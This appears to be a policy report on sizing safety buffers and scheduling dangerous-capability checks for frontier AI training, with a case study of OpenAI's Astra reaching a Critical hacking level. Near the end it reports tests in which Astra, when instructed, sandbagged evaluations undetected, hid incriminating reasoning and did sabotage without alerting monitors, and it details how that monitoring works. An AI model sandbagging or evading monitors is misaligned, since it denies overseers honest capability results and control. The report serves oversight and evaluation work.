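No major developer appears to have published a calibration, which would give the alert score, the score expected at the danger threshold, and evidence for how much effective compute separates the two.

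METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are not yet at the frontier, would have a company publish two sets of scores. The first, "early warning thresholds", are scores below which the company is confident that a model has not become dangerous. The second, "hazardous capability indicators", are its best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The company would also fit scaling laws to its dangerous-capability tests and justify in writing how much further it could safely scale up. Together, these would allow an outsider to calculate the buffer, but the template leaves the scores blank.

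Google's reports contain some of the information needed to estimate the buffer. In the hacking tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert level but not the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached an alert level for hacking. If those judgements were right and the threshold did not change, the buffer was larger than the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. But Google revised its framework between these models and did not express the distance in effective compute.

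The revision had a more visible effect on the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level, and Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it later concluded that the model had not. Under the revised framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert level, even though it did better than Deep Think on a test of planning laboratory work and about as well on a test of solving problems with viruses.

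Google said the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. It cited early results from a randomised uplift trial of novices doing laboratory work, and called the relationship between test scores and real risk an open question. A trial like this is the right kind of evidence for moving an alert level. But without the old and new alert scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the buffer the change used up.

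*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gave Google DeepMind only 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. It objected that the company neither described its safety buffer nor explained what determined how often it ran the tests. Version 3.1 of the company's framework, from April 2026, still gives no figure for the buffer. It does allow Google to update an alert level after a false alarm, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the threshold. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2023 for tests that turned out to have a buffer of more than 6×. Such rules are reasonable, but developers also need a rule for lowering the alert level after a near miss, because raising it after each false alarm and never lowering it will steadily shrink the buffer.

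Developers can measure the buffer after a model has crossed a threshold. For example, if OpenAI kept checkpoints from Astra's entire training run, it could test them in order to find where the model passed each alert level and where it crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. The ratio of effective compute between an alert level and the threshold would be a measured buffer. One measurement would not settle how large the next buffer should be, but it would be better evidence than any developer has published so far.

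Until then, calibration error is another reason for a larger buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that the alert level is as likely to be too close to the threshold as too far away, with a 5% chance that it is at least 3× closer than intended. Multiplying the earlier figures by this 3× would give a buffer of 4 × 5 × 3 = 60×. If the errors are independent, that buffer is too cautious, because the worst cases seldom coincide. The standard deviations of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here √(0.557² + 0.668²) = 0.870. A buffer of about 33× then keeps the risk at 5%, compared with 20× for a perfectly calibrated test.

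### Safety margins in the EU Code

European rules require a buffer but don't set its size. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, companies define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that is appropriate to the risk and takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

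- **Changes in the source of the risk**, such as capability gains after the assessment. In the formula, these are the growth between checks and during the lag.
- **Weaknesses in the assessment**, such as poor elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments. These correspond to the elicitation gap and to calibration error.
- **Failures of safeguards**, for example because users get around them or a model subverts them. The formula leaves these out because it concerns only the distance to the threshold.

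A company's past accuracy is especially useful for sizing the buffer. A company that has recorded its forecasts and alert levels can compare them with what later models did, and one with a poor record should need a wider buffer.

Companies must describe their margins in the Model Report, along with the conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A good report might state, for example, that the margin covers 4× more effective compute and an elicitation gap of 3×, and that those reasons no longer hold if either figure is higher. The European Commission also expects companies to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. The AI Office could compare that date with the company's schedule of checks. But a company can also meet these requirements in words, without giving numbers. The reports go to the AI Office,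 so the public may never see the margins.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer whose buffer is too small can check more often, pause training during tests, improve its elicitation or lower the alert level. The illustrative table compares check intervals and pauses for the 100-day run, with the same uncertain elicitation gap. It assumes a perfectly calibrated alert level, a 30-day evaluation and a model that was just under the alert level at the previous check. The figures for the two designs without pauses are for the check on day 25.

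| Interval | Training during tests | Chance of being past a 6× buffer | Buffer that holds the chance to 5% | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Paused | 89% | 30× | 30 days |
| 4× | Paused | 70% | 20× | 30 days |
| 2× | Paused | 23% | 10× | 90 days |
| 1.2× | Paused | 5% | 6× | 450 days |
| 4× | Continues | Certain | 44× | None |
| 2× | Continues | 75% | 22× | None |

**Shorter intervals** work well when tests are quick. A 1.2× interval makes a 6× buffer adequate, but it requires 15 pauses, which no company would accept if each lasted a month. With two-day automated tests, the same schedule would add only 30 days, though the automated tests would probably have a larger elicitation gap, which would offset some of the benefit. The burden of repeated testing was a concern even for the 2× rule that OpenAI adopted in 2023. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* cited estimates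 that the rule could require four to eight evaluations from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each with a pause, and doubted that OpenAI would do even four.

**Pausing** removes growth during the lag. In the table, it cuts the required buffer by more than half at the same interval. It leaves the training chips idle, though a developer can use them for other work, including the tests. As a compromise, a developer could let the model grow by 1.2× during a test and then wait. In the 100-day run, it would train from day 25 to day 30 and pause for the remaining 25 days of the evaluation. METR's template similarly lets a company train only as far as an approved safety case allows, and requires it to halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate.

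**Better elicitation** reduces the largest uncertainty in these examples and makes every other part of the scheme more reliable. Even a developer that tested continuously would need a 5× buffer if the 95th percentile of its elicitation gap were 5×. Better elicitation takes time, so a more thorough test may lengthen the lag. Google's 2024 framework allowed for more precise early warning tests instead of halting if a model reached the alert level before safeguards were ready.

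**Lowering the alert level** requires no extra tests, and no pauses until the alarm goes off, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose the true threshold is at ten times the final effective compute of the 100-day run. Even with a 5× elicitation gap, the finished model reaches only half the threshold. With a 6× buffer, it never reaches the alert level. With a 20× buffer, it passes the alert level on day 50, and the check on day 100 raises a false alarm. If effective compute grows 9× a year, the company's models are more than a year from the threshold if there is no elicitation gap, or about four months away if the gap is 5×.

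The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A company that holds a finished model for months could lose a great deal of revenue and its place in the market. Adding stronger safeguards is cheaper and easier to reverse. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company launched Claude Opus 4 with its stricter security and deployment measures before establishing that the model needed them. It could remove or adjust them later if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, and in the meantime it gained experience in running them.

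A developer could set two alert levels: a lower one, perhaps 20× short of the threshold, that triggers deeper tests and stronger security, and a higher one that stops training. False alarms at the lower level would be frequent but cause relatively little disruption. The higher level still needs its own buffer, which the developer can safely make smaller only if reaching the lower level also triggers more frequent checks.

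### Spacing checks by distance from the threshold

A fixed interval tests models too often when they are far from dangerous and too rarely when they are close. With adaptive spacing, the developer chooses each interval based on the result of the last check. Anthropic suggested a simple version, moving from 4× to 2× intervals for more dangerous models. Google has a looser version, with the option of testing more often when progress might exceed its buffer. In METR's template, the amount of further training depends each time on a new safety case, which a third party must approve.

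One possible rule is to make the next interval the square root of the distance to the alert level, which covers half of the remaining doublings. In the following illustrative example, the developer pauses training during tests, keeps every interval between 1.2× and 4×, and starts with a model 16× below the alert level.

| Check | Distance to the alert level beforehand | Interval | Position afterwards |
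|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16× | 4× | 4× below |
| 2 | 4× | 2× | 2× below |
| 3 | 2× | 1.4× | 1.4× below |
| 4 | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.2× below |
| 5 | 1.2× | 1.2× | At or just above the alert level |

The model can pass the alert level by no more than 1.2× before a check detects it. With the same elicitation gap as before, a 6× buffer therefore limits the chance of overshoot to 5%. A fixed 1.2× interval would give the same protection but require 16 checks instead of five. A fixed 4× interval would require only two or three checks but need a 20× buffer.

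The rule can also tolerate some error in the estimated starting distance. If the alert level was 8× away instead of 16×, the first check would find the model 2× below it, and the developer would shorten the next interval to 1.4×. If the alert level was only 3× away, the first interval would take the model 1.3× past it. The chance that the model had also passed the threshold would then be about 7%, slightly more than planned.

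But this works only if the developer can meaningfully estimate the model's distance from the alert level. A model that scores zero on a hacking test could be 2× or 200× away, and a skill that appears suddenly may give no warning. For such skills, a developer should keep the maximum interval short until it can measure partial progress, for example by scoring each step of a task or giving the model hints. It should also return to a short interval after a major change in training method, because the old estimate may no longer apply.

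## What happens when a check trips or comes too late

When a check trips, the developer has to decide what to do with the tested model and with the training run that is still improving it. The best response depends on whether stronger safeguards are ready and whether the model is near the danger threshold or already past it.

### Choosing a response

If the safeguards for the next level already exist, the developer only has to turn them on, which hardly interrupts the run. In 2023, Anthropic promised to make sure they were active before it continued training. However, the developer must have built the safeguards before it knew it would need them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts building safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

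If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and to document and test its procedures for pausing. Customers would keep access to existing models during the pause.

The analysis might show that the test had tripped too early, with a buffer of more than 6×, and that the model was not close to the next level of risk. Anthropic would then design new tests and update its policy before resuming training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put the matching security in place. A company that replaces a test its model has just tripped has a conflict of interest, so an outsider should see the model's results on both the old and new tests.

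Google's 2024 framework gave the company more choice when a model reached the alert level before safeguards were ready. Google would either put further deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise early warning tests. A more precise test makes sense when the first one was crude, but unless the developer also stops training, the model keeps improving while testers prepare the new test.

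A developer can also shorten the next interval, as Anthropic allowed in 2025 for a model just below a threshold. Suppose a model would reach the threshold at 1.5× its current effective compute. The usual 4× increase before the next check would take it to 2.7× the threshold, while a 1.4× increase would keep it just below.

The 2023 policy also covered overshoot. If a model had already passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, because a pause alone would not stop a thief from taking them. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the model was dangerous enough to delete. Afterwards, the company would investigate what had gone wrong and change its policy, for example by checking more often.

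Better elicitation might also reveal that a model already deployed to customers could pass the danger tests. Anthropic would then stop supplying it to new customers and look for serious risks in the existing uses. It expected that the safety buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. That was optimistic, because the 4× interval left little of the buffer unused.

By 2025, Anthropic preferred temporary protection to stopping. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause pretraining of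 any newer model whose effective compute had reached that of the model awaiting better security.

Neither of these versions is still in force. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause. The option of a step shorter than 4× ended when Anthropic stopped using a compute interval. Google can still test more often and revise an alert level after a false alarm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind described applying safety and security measures before a model reaches a threshold, as part of normal development. If those measures are ready in time, Google will rarely need a hold.

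OpenAI still had a written commitment to stop development when it needed one in August 2026. Its framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

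### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

Many checks end without a clear answer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, upgrade the safeguards, and then run a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

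The main advantage of this rule is that the developer can act without proof of danger. Finding out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon may take a long laboratory study, and the rule keeps stricter safeguards in place during the study. It also removes a reason to run weak tests, because an inconclusive test leads to the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic had been able to rule out that its earlier models had reached its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it launched the model with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It concluded that the model did not need ASL-4.

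OpenAI took the same approach to biology in 2025. In June, as its models approached the High threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts. In July, it launched ChatGPT Agent with the safeguards for a High model, although it had no definite evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Such a precaution can last a long time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra at the High level in biology as a precaution, more than a year after ChatGPT Agent. Astra exceeded OpenAI's alert level on three of four tests. On one of them, a set of 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, it answered 63% correctly, below the alert level of 80%. But Astra had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI thought that two of the tests might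 have become too easy to be useful, and that laboratory studies with people might eventually change its conclusion.

Being wrong under this rule costs money and inconveniences users, because stronger safeguards need staff and computing power and can block legitimate research. Anthropic expected there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

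The rule can also leave a developer without the information it needs to improve its checks. Once the developer has applied the stronger safeguards, it has less reason to find out whether the model actually crossed the threshold. If it never finds out, it can't measure how far the alert level was from the threshold, and it will set the next buffer with no better evidence than it had for the last one.

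Meanwhile, the developer has to watch for the next threshold, often with newer and less proven tests. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, and Astra stayed below the alert level on all of them. On a test of predicting how well altered virus shells will package, it scored 0.528 against a provisional alert level of 0.600. Three of the four tests were new. OpenAI struggled to set alert levels for them and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

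The consequences are much greater when crossing a threshold means stopping training. If a company strictly treats the Critical threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out, an inconclusive test could halt its most important training run. OpenAI faced this situation with Astra.

### How OpenAI responded to Astra

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026 and published it on 7 August, which it later gave as the date of the determination. It relied on preliminary evidence from expert assessments and from internal tests that showed significant advances in coding and hacking.

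OpenAI did not disclose which checkpoint it tested or how far along training was. Astra was probably in post-training by then, because OpenAI released it 27 days later and the training it reported pausing was reinforcement learning. One benchmark used software flaws made public between June and August, all after Astra's knowledge cutoff, which suggests that OpenAI had collected most of the pretraining data by about June. If the alarm did come after pretraining, the model already had much of its ability. OpenAI could still change the release, but it was probably too late to prevent the creation of dangerous weights.

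On 7 August, OpenAI began to impose stricter controls on Astra, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and encryption of the weights. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

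On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for stronger evidence that the models behaved as intended. A significant number of other Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research was due to move first.

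The two-week pause followed OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra evidence as reasons for slowing down, so it is unclear whether the capability check alone would have stopped any training.

Two weeks is short compared with the intervals and buffers discussed so far. If effective compute grows 9× to 81× a year, it grows 1.09× to 1.18× in two weeks. The benefit of the pause therefore came almost entirely from the security work OpenAI did during it. The hold on the largest run probably mattered more for capability, because that run would have produced a stronger model.

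### The new monitoring

Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to every use of the model with tools.

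The system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. This applies the cannot-rule-out rule to a single incident. The activity could continue for an hour if both steps take the full time.

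OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Unlike a pause, this demand is ongoing, and the estimate gives a developer some idea of how much computing to plan for before a model reaches this level. Monitoring can limit the harm a model does during training, but it can't replace a capability check because it doesn't measure how capable the model is.

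### What the framework required

A strict reading of the Critical rule would have stopped all further development of Astra until OpenAI had specified a suitable standard. OpenAI instead stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let some Astra training and testing continue. One defense is that on 7 August the company had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. Another is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its standards, which it was doing at the time.

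Neither defence is fully satisfying. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" even for models it forecasts will become Critical. The statements of 7 and 18 August describe many controls, but neither gives a date when OpenAI had a complete standard for Critical models. The best available date is 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, as it reported on 1 September. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

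OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after the warning, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It therefore had to define a Critical standard when it already had a model that might need one.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee provides oversight. The recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, so pausing individual workloads fits the framework better than a complete halt would have.

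### From warning to release

OpenAI's stronger evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

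An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to develop attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published expert results cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's decision that Astra met the threshold was reasonable, but it involved judgement and erred on the side of caution.

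OpenAI announced that decision on 1 September and released Astra two days later, arguing that the safeguards now reduced the risk enough. On tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence.

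OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports a finding that weakens this argument: Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

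If a model can hide its ability when told to, a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, both at release and in later checks. Testers will need methods that don't depend on the model's written reasoning, such as fine-tuning the model on the task.

### Reactions to the slowdown

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether a company chooses to or has to, rather than accepting a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But he expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

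OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as what the company had always said it would do if capabilities outstripped safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether.

An older criticism of OpenAI's framework also applies to the Astra release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, which makes the document a weak commitment. OpenAI had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it released Astra, and it decided what was sufficient. The decision would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had set a maximum failure rate before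 the tests.

### Late checks and late findings

The clearest case of a late check is the three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. The delay made little difference, because even if effective compute were growing 81× a year, it would rise by less than 4% in three days.

Some of the company's tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which was a more serious problem than the delay. A check done on time with poor elicitation can miss far more than a thorough one that finishes three days late. An outside reviewer who looked only at the dates would have found the delay but missed the poor elicitation.

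A check can also take place on time and reach the wrong conclusion. This may have happened with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but METR thought it plausible that its July models had already crossed it. If so, the finding came almost four months late. If not, Anthropic may have recognised the threshold in advance.

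Astra may be another late finding, depending on when it first reached the Critical level, which tests of stored checkpoints could establish. If it crossed in early August, the check worked almost perfectly, but if it crossed in June, the company had a Critical model for weeks without the safeguards it required. In 2023, Anthropic promised a detailed investigation after any overshoot. That would be a good rule for every developer, provided someone first establishes whether an overshoot happened.

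### What an outside reviewer should ask

A reviewer should start with the dates and training records, because they are the hardest to reinterpret later. The reviewer can use them to work out how much effective compute the model gained between checks and compare that with the buffer. The reviewer should then examine the test results and how much effort the testers put into elicitation. Records made at the time are better evidence than a summary written for the review, especially if the company changed an alert level after seeing the score.

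When a company pauses training, the reviewer should find out exactly what stopped, because a company can truthfully announce a pause in one kind of training while other runs continue on the same model. Computer logs show which jobs ran, and written approvals show who allowed each one to restart and on what evidence.

Given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, the reviewer and the company should also agree in advance on what the reviewer may publish. The reviewer may have to keep technical details secret but should still be free to publish whether each check was on time, whether the company followed its own rules and how confident the reviewer is.

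| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| When did each check fall due, and when did the result arrive? | The schedule, a daily log of effective compute, and dated test results |
| Which version of the model did the testers use? | The checkpoint's identifier and date, its stage of training, and any later fine-tuning |
| How much did the model improve before the company made a decision? | Effective compute when the software saved the checkpoint and on the day of the decision |
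| Did anyone change the alert level or the test? | Every dated version of the test plan, with scores on the old and new versions |
| How hard did the testers try to bring out the model's abilities? | Transcripts, tools, number of attempts, and results from a stronger effort on the same checkpoint |
| Could the company rule out the threshold? | The full capability report, internal objections, and outside testers' original reports |
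| Were the safeguards ready before the model needed them? | The dated security standard, results of attempts to break it, and logs of access to the weights |
| What stopped after the alarm, and what continued? | Logs of training jobs, a list of exemptions, and the approval for each restart |
| When did the model actually cross the threshold? | Stored checkpoints and the results of testing them in order |
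| What did the company change afterwards? | The investigation report, the revised schedule and buffer, and the minutes of the board committee |
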